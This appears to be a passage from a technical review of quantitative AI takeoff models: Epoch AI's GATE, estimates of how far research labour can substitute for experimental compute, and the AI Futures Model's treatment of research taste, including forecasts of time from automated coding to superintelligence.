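Λ(S) = (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S₀)

φ is the difficulty exponent, which the earlier equations call β, and θ is a constant that makes the model match the initial growth rate. The last factor, Λ, starts at 1 and shrinks to zero as software approaches its maximum. If the maximum is four OOMs away, Λ is a half after two OOMs of progress. Davidson and Houlden also slow progress near a ceiling, but they do it by lowering r.

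| Input | Default | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ, returns to spending | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 | Progress of the chess program Stockfish, adjusted for the price of labour |
| φ, difficulty exponent | 0.32 | 0.1 to 1 | Epoch's estimates of returns to software research |
| Initial spending | $5 billion a year | $1 billion to $25 billion | 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each |
| Initial growth of software | 70% a year | Doubling every 8 months to every 2 years | Measured trends, lowered by judgement |
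| Maximum efficiency | 10,000 times the 2025 level | 50 to 100 million times | Three rough arguments |

The paper is inconsistent about these numbers. It gives initial spending as both $5 billion and $10 billion, and the maximum as both 10,000 and 100,000. Its table of software inputs lists 0.0625 as the default for λ, apparently because someone swapped the default with the bottom of the range. The documentation matches the defaults above except for φ.

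Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues get the λ of 0.14 by multiplying 0.4, an estimate of the effect of human labour on Stockfish, by 0.35. The 0.35 reflects that extra money partly pushes up the price of labour, so doubling the budget buys only about 27% more research. They calculate φ without this adjustment, dividing 0.4 by 1.25, Epoch's earlier estimate of the returns to software research, to get 0.32. The returns are therefore 1.25 for labour but only 0.14/0.32 ≈ 0.44 for dollars.

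The documentation instead lists returns of 1.25 next to a λ of 0.14. Taken together, those two numbers imply a φ of 0.112. The choice affects how quickly progress slows as software improves:

| Software improved by | Pace on a constant budget (φ = 0.32) | Budget needed to keep the initial pace (φ = 0.32) | Pace on a constant budget (φ = 0.112) | Budget needed to keep the initial pace (φ = 0.112) |
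|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 36% of initial pace | 1,500× | 58% of initial pace | 49× |
| 100× | 11% | 5 million× | 30% | 5,600× |
| 1,000× | 3% | 140 billion× | 12% | 5 million× |

World output is about 22,000 times the initial research budget. Unless the economy first grew enormously, the planner could not maintain even the initial pace long enough to reach a thousandfold improvement with either value of φ.

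### Room for four orders of magnitude

If software can improve by a factor of at most 10,000, it can gain only four orders of magnitude in total. It therefore can't gain five in a year, or over any longer period, however much the planner spends. With a maximum of 100,000, the paper's other figure, software would approach a gain of five orders of magnitude but never reach it.

Epoch AI chose a low default for GATE's ceiling on algorithmic improvement, about four OOMs. This is the lowest of three estimates, and it assumes that algorithms will improve as much again as they have since 2014. Another estimate, about ten OOMs, is the gap between the computation used to train a leading image classifier and a rough theoretical minimum. The third, 12 OOMs, is the gap between the estimated 10^36 operations needed to train human-level AI and the 10^24 that a brain performs in 30 years. Epoch AI calls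 the parameter highly speculative in its documentation and allows values from 100 to 10^12. Davidson and Houlden use a median of 11 OOMs, counted from the later date at which ASARA arrives.

Raising the ceiling would not be enough, because money has so little effect on the pace. Suppose the planner wanted software to improve ten times as fast as it does at the start. Spending would have to rise by a factor of

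10^(1/0.14) ≈ 14 million

which is $70 quadrillion a year, or over 600 times world output. If the planner spent the entire output of the world on software research and nobody ate, the pace would rise about fourfold, and software would improve by less than one OOM in the year. A tenfold pace wouldn't be enough for five OOMs anyway. At 70% a year, software improves by only 0.23 OOM, so five OOMs would require about 22 times the initial pace.

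The result depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Spending needed for a tenfold pace | Compared with initial spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0625, bottom of the range | $5 × 10^25 | 10^16× |
| 0.14, default | $70 quadrillion | 14 million× |
| 0.4, without the adjustment for labour prices | $1.6 trillion | 316× |
| 1, top of the range | $50 billion | 10× |

In the bottom row, the planner could speed up software progress a thousandfold for $5 trillion, less than 5% of world output. Software would then reach its ceiling within a year or so. This explosion would come from higher spending, without any help from AI.

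### AI labour never enters software research

In GATE, AI affects software research only by making the world richer. If AI doubled world output and the planner kept spending the same share of it on software research, the research budget would double and software would improve about 10% faster (2^0.14 ≈ 1.10). If output grew tenfold, software would improve 38% faster.

Even after full automation, the loop remains weak. Once AI can do every task at its minimum running cost, doubling software doubles the number of digital workers on the same chips. With ordinary capital fixed, that raises output by 57%, an elasticity of 0.65. If research keeps its share of output and returns to software research are 0.44, the equivalent of r is 0.65 × 0.44, or about 0.28. Using the documentation's returns of 1.25 instead would make it 0.81. The equivalent of r can exceed 1 only with the documentation's figure,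 and only if ordinary capital grows at least 43% as fast as the digital workforce. World output would then have to grow at least 80% as fast as software.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They say that GATE technically allows several orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, but only if the entire economy grows at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year. They therefore consider a software intelligence explosion, as people usually describe it, impossible in the model.

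This follows from how Epoch AI set up the model and is not evidence about AI research. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues measured research input in dollars so that they wouldn't have to track human and AI researchers separately. They add that total spending becomes a more relevant measure as AI takes over more of the work. But once AI does the research, better software lets the same budget run more AI researchers, while in GATE that budget still buys the same research input as before.

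The paper's own numbers show how much this matters. Suppose AI did all the software research and the planner could buy as much AI labour as it liked without driving up the price. The adjustment for labour prices would no longer apply, so λ would be 0.4, and research labour would grow in proportion to S on a constant budget. Leaving out the ceiling and the need for experiments,

growth rate of S ∝ S^0.4 · S^(−0.32) = S^0.08

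Each doubling would take about 5% less time than the last. The same evidence that gives 0.44 for dollars gives an r of 1.25 for AI labour, which is above the threshold for an explosion and close to Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2. Some later models put AI labour directly into both software and hardware research.

The $5 billion spending figure is also incomplete because it covers only salaries. GATE has no separate input for experiments, and the planner never has to choose between using chips for research and using them to train or run models. The model therefore can't show whether a shortage of experimental compute would stop an explosion.

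The model also moves in one-year steps. Better software in one year raises output and research budgets that year, and the research improves software the next year. These steps are too long to show Forethought's fastest runs, in which software doubles many times in a few months, even if the equation allowed them. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues report that shorter steps give similar answers, but that finding applies to a model without such fast feedback loops.

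Finally, GATE assumes that AI doesn't speed up research in the rest of the economy. It holds total factor productivity constant, meaning the output from given amounts of labour and capital, so this release excludes AI that discovers better materials, drugs or manufacturing methods. Allowing such discoveries would often make growth run to infinity in finite time, and the planner's problem of maximising welfare would then have no usable solution. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them may make their estimates of economic growth too conservative.

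### What happens when people run it

When Epoch AI (2025) launched *GATE*, it reported that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. In the model, economic growth rose to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3% a year while AI was automating the economy. Even with modest returns to hardware and software research, the world accumulated enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

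Three months later, Potlogea and Ho reported that in the default run, growth passes 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70%. World output grows by 23% in 2027. People worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year for their work, so starting to replace that labour earlier is worth enough for the planner to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025.

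More and better chips must supply at least four of the nearly 11 orders of magnitude between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and full automation, because longer thinking provides at most 2.5 and software at most four. If the planner put the whole $25 trillion into software research, software would improve only 3.3 times as fast as at the start.

Potlogea and Ho describe the 23% figure as far too aggressive to be plausible. They tested three optional additions to the model that might lower it. The first makes the planner undervalue research, as a company would if competitors shared the benefits. The second makes investors unsure whether AI can automate more than 30% of tasks. The third prevents displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three included, the modeled economy still grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year around full automation.

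The research wedge alone hardly changed investment in 2025. One reason may be the low λ, which means that dividing research spending by ten, the setting Potlogea and Ho used, slows software progress by only 28%. The wedge and investor uncertainty together lowered the planner's initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho say they don't know why the gap is so large. They take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but also say that investors may have noticed something the model gets wrong.

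### Economists' objections

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the chance of growth that fast in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Benzell then tried to find settings for the online model that would prevent an economic takeoff, but could not. With the most pessimistic settings it accepted, the world economy was still growing by 10% a year in 2030. He argued that a tool for exploring scenarios should allow for one in which AI doesn't transform the economy.

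Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE leaves out real bottlenecks, such as the time businesses take to adopt new technology and the robots needed for physical work. But they worry that adding bottlenecks until growth looks reasonable would force the model to produce the answer someone wanted. They also note that some AI researchers criticise GATE as too conservative, because it rules out a software intelligence explosion. They conclude that great confidence isn't justified either for or against explosive growth. That is a sensible reading of the economic results, but those results provide little evidence about software, because the model's assumptions largely determine the answer there.

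Benzell and Fradkin were most doubtful about the link between compute and automation. Fradkin found that shortening the range of compute over which automation happens, from 55% to 40% of the distance to full automation, delayed the surge in growth by a year, although nobody knows the right value. Benzell objected that the model uses one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, so driving a bus and trimming a hedge substitute for each other as well as any other two tasks. He also wondered why the model starts with 10% of tasks automated. Epoch AI chose that figure to match the share of world output that people already spend on running computers, rather than by counting the tasks that machines do.

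They also questioned whether money can buy research so directly. Benzell compared the assumption to putting fancier beanbag chairs in an AI lab, and asked whether progress depends on a few geniuses instead. Fradkin thought plenty of people could become excellent AI researchers, but it would be hard to get them to switch. GATE's low λ already reflects some of this scarcity, but the model includes no way for AI to relieve it.

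GATE has a single planner who makes every decision, so no training runs are duplicated. Benzell would divide the training compute by five to account for five competing labs, though he accepted that this might delay the results by only a year, since compute grows by orders of magnitude. Fradkin thought competition would matter less than companies' tendency to underinvest when they can't capture all the benefits of their research.

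The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, was more favourable. He praised its treatment of physical limits and bottleneck tasks, and thought a leading economics journal might publish it. His main concern was that the model uses a fixed number to describe how people and AI complement each other. An AI that starts as an assistant to experienced staff might later manage or replace them, and he expected many of the model's predictions to be fragile if this relationship changed. He also disliked the idea that the economy accumulates digital workers, since it actually accumulates algorithms and chips. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues call the idea a metaphor that keeps the model simple.

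Golub recommended studying taxes and subsidies that would push investment away from the planner's choice. He doubted that companies necessarily do too little AI research, because they also ignore the harm it might cause, such as losing control of weapons. Greenblatt, the other reviewer, thought GATE did better than earlier takeoff models at showing how AI could earn money to build more chip factories.

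### Limits of the compute-based approach

GATE counts all progress as effective compute, so it treats algorithms that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities the same as algorithms that make new abilities possible. It also leaves out data, so the planner never runs short of text or examples of physical work.

Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues cite research suggesting that the time it takes to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Full automation in GATE requires a run of about 10^30 physical operations, even with software at its default ceiling and the maximum use of longer thinking. Full automation could therefore come later than it does in GATE, or not at all if the lower figure is right.

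GATE's most serious gap for studying a software explosion is that it leaves out AI researchers far better than any person, which Davidson and Houlden expect to account for most of the progress in an explosion. Training in GATE is valuable mainly because it lets AI do more of the tasks that humans do, so the planner stops training once AI can do them all. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that GATE is likely to make poor predictions near full automation and beyond.

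The documentation also says that the results depend on the assumptions and are not Epoch AI's forecasts. It says that some settings produce errors because the program fails to find the best plan. About a year after the release, Epoch AI described GATE as having more than forty parameters, a clunky solution method, and additions that can make the simulation especially unstable.

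## Whitfill and Wu's estimate of whether labour can replace computing power

Unlike GATE, Forethought's equation includes experiments, but it assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a lack of them. If that assumption is wrong, a shortage of chips could stop an explosion even when r is high. A company with a million automated researchers and no new chips could plan its experiments better, but eventually it would reach the limit of what its hardware could provide. Progress would then slow, because each further improvement takes more experiments than the last.

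How soon this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate σ for AI companies. They got two estimates, one that would allow an explosion and one that would rule it out.

### The ceiling on research input

Economists usually describe this kind of dependence with a constant-elasticity (CES) production function. In the notation of the earlier equations, it replaces R = L^α · C^(1−α) with

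R = [α · L^ρ + (1 − α) · C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L and C are multiples of their present levels, so R starts at 1. As σ approaches 1, this becomes the old formula. If σ is above 1, labour alone can raise R without limit, and more quickly than before. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed, R can then never exceed

(1 − α)^(1/ρ) = [1/(1 − α)]^(σ/(1−σ))

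With equal weights on labour and compute, adding labour can multiply research input by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). When σ is 0.5, this limit is 2, so an unlimited number of perfect researchers would only double research input.

If λ is 1, the pace of software progress rises in proportion to research input. Five OOMs in a year is ten times Aschenbrenner's trend, so the ceiling has to be at least ten, which requires a σ of at least about 0.77. With the sixfold yearly trend that Ho and colleagues estimate, a σ of 0.73 would be enough. If λ is 0.6, research input has to rise 46-fold to make progress ten times as fast, and the minimum σ rises to 0.85.

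In practice σ would have to be higher still. The last column of the table assumes a trend of half an order of magnitude a year, a workforce that jumps 1,000-fold and then grows with the software, a λ of 0.6, and an r of 1 at today's mix of labour and compute.

| σ | Ceiling on research input | Research input with 1,000 times the labour | OOMs in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× | 0.6 |
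| 0.7 | 5× | 4.5× | 0.9 |
| 0.77 | 10× | 7× | 1.1 |
| 0.83 | 32× | 10× | 1.4 |
| 0.87 | 100× | 13× | 1.7 |
| 0.91 | 1,000× | 18× | 2.1 |
| 1 | none | 32× | 4.0 |

A workforce a thousand times larger falls far short of the higher ceilings, and ideas keep getting harder to find. Even with unlimited labour from the first day, software would gain five orders of magnitude in the year only if σ were about 0.9.

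The weights matter almost as much as σ. Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute provides two-thirds of research input. That share would lower the ceiling at a σ of 0.7 from 5 to 2.6, and raise the minimum σ needed for a tenfold pace from 0.77 to 0.85. If compute provided only a third, the ceiling at a σ of 0.7 would be 13.

### A value borrowed from manufacturing

Before Whitfill and Wu, people arguing about σ had to use estimates from other industries. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cited a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Erdil and Barnett wrote that a σ this low would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

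They don't show the calculation, but the CES function supports them. As labour grows while compute stays fixed, labour's share of research input falls, and r falls with it. At a σ of 0.7 and equal weights, ten times as much labour cuts r by 46%, so an explosion that began with an r of 1.8 or less would stop accelerating by the time labour had grown tenfold. Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 would drop below 1 once labour had little more than doubled. Full automation would push it below 1 immediately, because a thousandfold jump in the workforce cuts r by nine-tenths. Research input would rise 4.5-fold, and progress would slow from then on.

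Erdil and Barnett also noted that, of the software fields they considered, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each three- to fourfold a year. That suggests compute matters, but as they acknowledge, it doesn't show how far thinking could replace it. They argued in early 2025 that software libraries and coding assistants had already automated much of the programming in research without any dramatic acceleration. But AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, according to Chan and colleagues.

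Epoch AI conceded that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research and that it could be 1 or more, but treated a software-only explosion as unlikely by default. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the next decade while the stock of compute at most doubled. He called his arguments "not very strong" and thought an explosion would be about as likely as not if they failed.

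### What wages and chip prices reveal

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from what companies bought. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more of whichever input has become cheaper, and the size of the shift reveals how well one can stand in for the other. For a company that behaves this way, the CES function gives

ln(research compute / staff) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

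If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company responds by quadrupling its compute per employee, σ is 2. If it keeps compute per employee the same, σ is 0.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The regressions use 27 yearly observations, although the years Whitfill and Wu list add up to 25. Each company has its own constant in the regressions, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the result. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025.

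Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ is 2.58. If that is right, fixed compute would set no ceiling and wouldn't reduce r in the long run. Ho and Whitfill wouldn't need to divide their estimates of r by three, and those estimates would remain 1.2 to 1.9.

The other version assumes that useful experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. An experiment large enough to be useful for GPT-2 may be too small to be useful for GPT-4. Whitfill and Wu therefore replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which is research compute divided by training compute. This adds training compute to the regression and gives an estimated σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

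Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, growth can become explosive only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. But a negative β would also let a fixed human staff produce explosive growth without any automation, which they consider fairly implausible.

They repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ, baseline version | σ, frontier-experiments version |
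|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but for the baseline, the estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. At equal weights, that estimate implies a ceiling of about 325. Its standard error is 0.10, so the ceiling could easily be as low as 14 or too high to matter.

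### Why the two versions disagree

The same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose the price of compute halves while a company's wages and staff stay the same. The company then trains a model four times as large and uses four times as much compute for research.

In the baseline version, compute became half as expensive and the company used four times as much of it per employee, so σ is 2. In the frontier version, the input is an experiment of a fixed size relative to the largest model. Each experiment took four times the compute at half the price, so it cost twice as much as before. The company ran just as many experiments per employee despite the higher cost, so σ is 0.

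Compute became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, but training runs grew so quickly that an experiment near the frontier became more expensive. Companies still shifted their spending towards compute. If they were buying raw computation, this suggests they were replacing labour with compute as it became cheaper. If they were buying frontier experiments, it suggests they paid the higher price because labour could not replace those experiments.

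Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The baseline has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate, and the estimate changes greatly. The change could also mean that both versions are wrong.

### The missing figures for research compute

Research compute, which companies don't publish, is the least reliable number in the dataset. Whitfill and Wu took Epoch AI's estimates of the computation used to train each company's notable models and divided them by three. The ratio comes from a report by the news site The Information on OpenAI's spending in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year.

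This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, so Whitfill and Wu warn that their frontier estimate could be badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so once the regression accounts for training compute, only the number of employees is left to explain. The frontier version accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but much of that close fit comes from how they constructed the data.

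A related problem is that the baseline regression overstates σ if it attributes all growth in research compute per employee to prices. In these data, that ratio rises whenever a company trains a bigger model, and companies had reasons to do that besides cheaper chips, such as the discovery that larger models work better and the investment that followed. Whitfill and Wu include the general problem among their limitations.

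The ratio of experiment to training compute is also in doubt. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments, which would make the ratio nine to one instead of one to three. Much of what The Information counted as training may have been experimentation. A constant error wouldn't affect σ, but if the ratio changed as the companies grew, both estimates are biased.

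The other inputs involve guesswork too. The headcounts don't separate researchers from sales or office staff. Reliable pay data exist only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's first three years, and the other pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The data also don't account for differences in researchers' ability or speed, although automated researchers would differ from today's staff in both.

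### Davidson's reply on compute

A few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, Davidson answered Erdil and Barnett in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of σ for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which imply ceilings between 2 and 100 at equal weights. He gives several reasons not to apply these estimates to AI research.

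Most studies observe the ratio of labour to capital varying by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates of how easily labour can replace capital tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses need time to invent methods that make good use of an abundant input. Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AI could reorganise its own research in days or weeks. He adds that AI might improve by several routes, including better scaffolding and AI-generated data, and that a shortage of compute would have to block all of them to stop an explosion.

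Davidson also considers the low ceilings implausible in themselves, because researchers with unlimited time to think could save compute on experiments, optimise every part of the software and come up with much better ideas. A washing-machine factory offers few such opportunities. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and therefore thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. Because he derived this range from his opinion about the ceiling, it isn't separate evidence that the ceiling is high.

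Forethought concludes that compute probably wouldn't hold back an explosion in its early stages, because any σ between 0.83 and 1 gives similar results until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The CES function shows a larger difference across that range. With 1,000 times the labour, research input rises 32-fold at a σ of 1 but only 10-fold at 0.83. If r is 1.2 at today's mix of labour and compute, it would fall to about 0.5 at a σ of 0.83, so progress would slow from the start. After that increase in labour, r would stay above 1 only if σ were above 0.95.

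Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. He and Houlden set σ to 1 in their later simulation, which is one reason to treat its results as optimistic about speed.

The history of AI companies gives him some support. In the CES function, a shortage of either input limits the value of adding more of the other, so a shortage of researchers should limit the value of extra chips. Compute per employee has grown enormously, so if σ were well below 1, the share of companies' budgets spent on compute should be shrinking by now. Instead, it has grown. This is evidence against a low σ for raw compute, but it is much weaker evidence if companies need frontier experiments, which have become more expensive.

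### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Another of Davidson's objections would make σ irrelevant. Better software lets the same chips run more experiments on models of a given capability, as well as more automated researchers. When efficiency doubles, both inputs double, so research input doubles whatever σ is:

growth rate of S ∝ S^λ · S^(−β) = S^(λ−β)

Progress then accelerates if λ/β > 1, with no reduction for fixed compute. Chan and colleagues got a tenfold pace in 17 months from this calculation.

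But it holds only if experiments on models of a given capability remain useful. A company will probably use better algorithms to train better models on the same chips, so an experiment that resembles the newest model will take as much hardware as before. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, algorithmic gains cancel out because they make research and training more efficient in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues accept this reasoning and conclude that an explosion isn't possible if the necessary experiments grow in proportion to the frontier.

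A company could avoid the problem for a while by holding its models' capability constant. Training each generation and running experiments would then take less compute, and more copies would fit on the chips. But Davidson and Houlden expect most of the gains in an explosion to come from smarter AI, and the company would be postponing those gains.

Davidson also replies with historical evidence. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. If σ were zero, a decade of hiring would have added nothing to research input, and progress should have slowed as ideas became harder to find. This is a good argument against a σ of zero, but it's less decisive against a low σ, because growing hardware may have kept supplying new easy ideas, as Eth and Davidson suggested.

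Better evidence comes from the compute used to make past discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in the large language models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the amount of computation used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year.

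Training runs have grown much faster than that, by four to five times a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. So the computing power needed for the most compute-intensive discoveries seems to have risen roughly with the square root of frontier scale. Barnett's figures therefore fall about halfway between Whitfill and Wu's baseline, which assumes that this requirement doesn't rise with scale, and their frontier version, which assumes that it rises in proportion to scale.

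They can't settle the matter, though. Researchers with plenty of chips may have used more than they needed. It's also unclear whether compute use rose because models became larger, which would largely stop if the number of chips were fixed, or because researchers ran out of ideas that needed little compute, which an explosion would speed up. And half of the innovations may have provided much less than half of the progress. Josephson and colleagues studied this last question in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) and found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

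Chan and colleagues think that more research could plausibly improve methods for extrapolating from small models to large ones. If automated researchers became good enough at extrapolating, the number of full-sized experiments would matter much less. But small experiments could instead become less and less informative as frontier models grow larger.

### Experiments that could measure σ

The main 2026 papers that deal with σ contain no new estimate of it for labour and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive.

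*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. However, this is the value GATE uses for substitution between tasks, not between labour and computing power, and Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute. In that model, learning σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. This doesn't show that σ matters little when chips are the bottleneck, because the bottleneck in the model is work that only people can do, and better AI reduces that work without adding chips.

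Whitfill and Wu planned to measure σ with randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues describe how an AI company could do this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest replacing the human labour with AI agents, which would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill had also proposed randomising compute budgets and testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs carry over to large ones.

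A survey about the effect of doubling the number of researchers would probably reveal little about σ. With equal weights, doubling raises research input by 38% if σ is 0.7 and by 41% if σ is 1, a difference no manager could detect. With 100 times the labour, research input rises 3.7-fold if σ is 0.7 and tenfold if σ is 1. A useful trial would therefore have to change the ratio of labour to compute by a factor of about 100, which is affordable only with AI labour. It would also need to cover several model sizes, because measuring σ only on small models can't show whether the compute that research needs grows as frontier models get larger.

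## The AI Futures Model and the role of research taste

A company that is short of chips for experiments can still learn more from each experiment by choosing better ones. This skill, called research taste, drives the fastest explosions in the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Project, which also published AI 2027, released the model in December 2025. The group had previously used one method to predict when AI would automate coding and another to predict what would follow. The new model simulates both, and the company's stock of chips keeps growing throughout. With Eli Lifland's median parameters, better taste alone is almost enough to sustain an acceleration, but not quite.

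### From coding to superintelligence

The model's first milestone is an automated coder, meaning AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This is easier to reach than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which also had to outpace and outnumber the human engineers. The next milestone, as in AI 2027, is the superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the company's best researcher in research taste. From then on, the AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, or until progress slows and further gains require more chips.

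The team bases its forecast of when the automated coder will arrive on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the coding tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The team extrapolates the trend in time horizons against effective compute instead of calendar time, because it expects growth in chips and staff to slow. It then guesses what time horizon an automated coder would need. In December, Kokotajlo's guess was three years and Lifland's was about 130 years.

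The result is an estimate of the effective compute at which AI can do all coding. Before that point, the automated share of coding tasks rises along an S-shaped curve. Tasks substitute poorly for one another in the model, so the ones that still need people limit the overall pace of coding.

### How experiments and taste combine

The simulation combines coding labour L and experimental compute C into experiment throughput X, roughly the number of experiments the company can complete. Multiplying X by taste T gives research effort, which improves the software S. With the labour weight α and the parallel-work exponent λ defined as before, and leaving out scaling constants, the equations are

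X = [α · L^(λρ) + (1 − α) · C^(ζρ)]^(1/ρ)

dS/dt = T · X · S^(1−β)

By default, λ is 0.5, so quadrupling the number of coders doubles the effective labour. The exponent ζ is 0.65, so ten times as many chips provide 4.5 times the effective compute. The default ρ is −0.155, equivalent to a σ of 0.87, so adding coding labour alone can raise output only up to a limit.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that unlimited coding labour would make research about 15 times as fast. That fits a compute weight of about two-thirds, the share Ho and Whitfill guessed for OpenAI. Even this ceiling is far out of reach in practice, because with these values, multiplying coding labour by 100 only doubles experiment throughput, and multiplying it by 10,000 raises throughput 3.5-fold.

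Compute does not limit the gains from taste in this way, because taste multiplies the value of every experiment. If an AI chooses experiments that are ten times as informative, research effort rises tenfold on the same chips. The model does cap taste itself, but the team says this cap usually has little effect on the way to superintelligence.

### Whether taste can sustain the acceleration

The model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment, with the median researcher at a company set to 1. Taste follows a lognormal distribution, in which the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much value as the median, a figure based mainly on surveys. A company's overall taste is the average across its researchers, and AI replaces each researcher whose taste it overtakes. Overall taste therefore rises slowly while AI is replacing the weakest researchers, then rises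 in step with the AI's own taste.

In the model, the AI's research taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each order of magnitude of effective compute. Nobody had publicly measured this rate when the team built the model, so they looked at how quickly AI went from ordinary to top human performance in other skills and assumed that taste would improve similarly.

The outcome depends on two exponents. The first, m, is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) by which taste improves when software improves by one OOM. With Lifland's median parameters, m is 0.248, so a tenfold increase in software efficiency multiplies taste by 1.8. The second, the difficulty exponent β, counteracts this gain. The team sets β by running the simulation from the early 2010s and matching past progress. Its median is 0.315, which means the company must slightly more than double its cumulative research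 effort for each further OOM.

With coding labour and compute held constant, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m−β). Taste alone can therefore sustain an acceleration only if m is greater than β, a condition the team calls a taste-only singularity. The exponent m corresponds to λα in Forethought's equation, so the returns to research r are m/β, or about 0.79, compared with Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2.

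At these medians, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, whereas in AI 2027 each took about 30% less time than the last. But the uncertainty is wide. Taste alone sustains an acceleration in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in AI 2027.

An r of 0.79 would not by itself prevent software from improving by five OOMs in a year. Each OOM would take 17% longer than the one before, so all five would take about seven times as long as the first. To fit all five into a year, the first would have to take 52 days. At the sixfold yearly trend that Ho and colleagues estimated, an OOM takes about 15 months, so research would have to start out roughly nine times as fast as that trend.

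A superhuman AI researcher might just about provide that. Its research taste is worth 3.4 times the average of a human staff, and having 100 to 10,000 times as much coding labour would multiply research speed by a further 2 to 3.5. Together these make research 7 to 12 times as fast as it would be at the same company without AI. The speedup over today's rate would be somewhat smaller, unless more chips compensated for the easy ideas having already been used. AI 2027 gave this milestone a multiplier of 25 relative to research without AI.

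### Forecasts of the time to superintelligence

Lifland and Kokotajlo treat the simulation as one input to their forecasts and adjust its results by judgement. The table gives the time from full coding automation to superintelligence. Kokotajlo's probabilities are only the bounds that his median implies.

| Forecast | Median | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with Lifland's parameters | 5 years | 26% | 43% |
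| Lifland, after adjustment | 2 years | 30% | 60% |
| Kokotajlo, after adjustment | 1.5 years | under 50% | over 50% |

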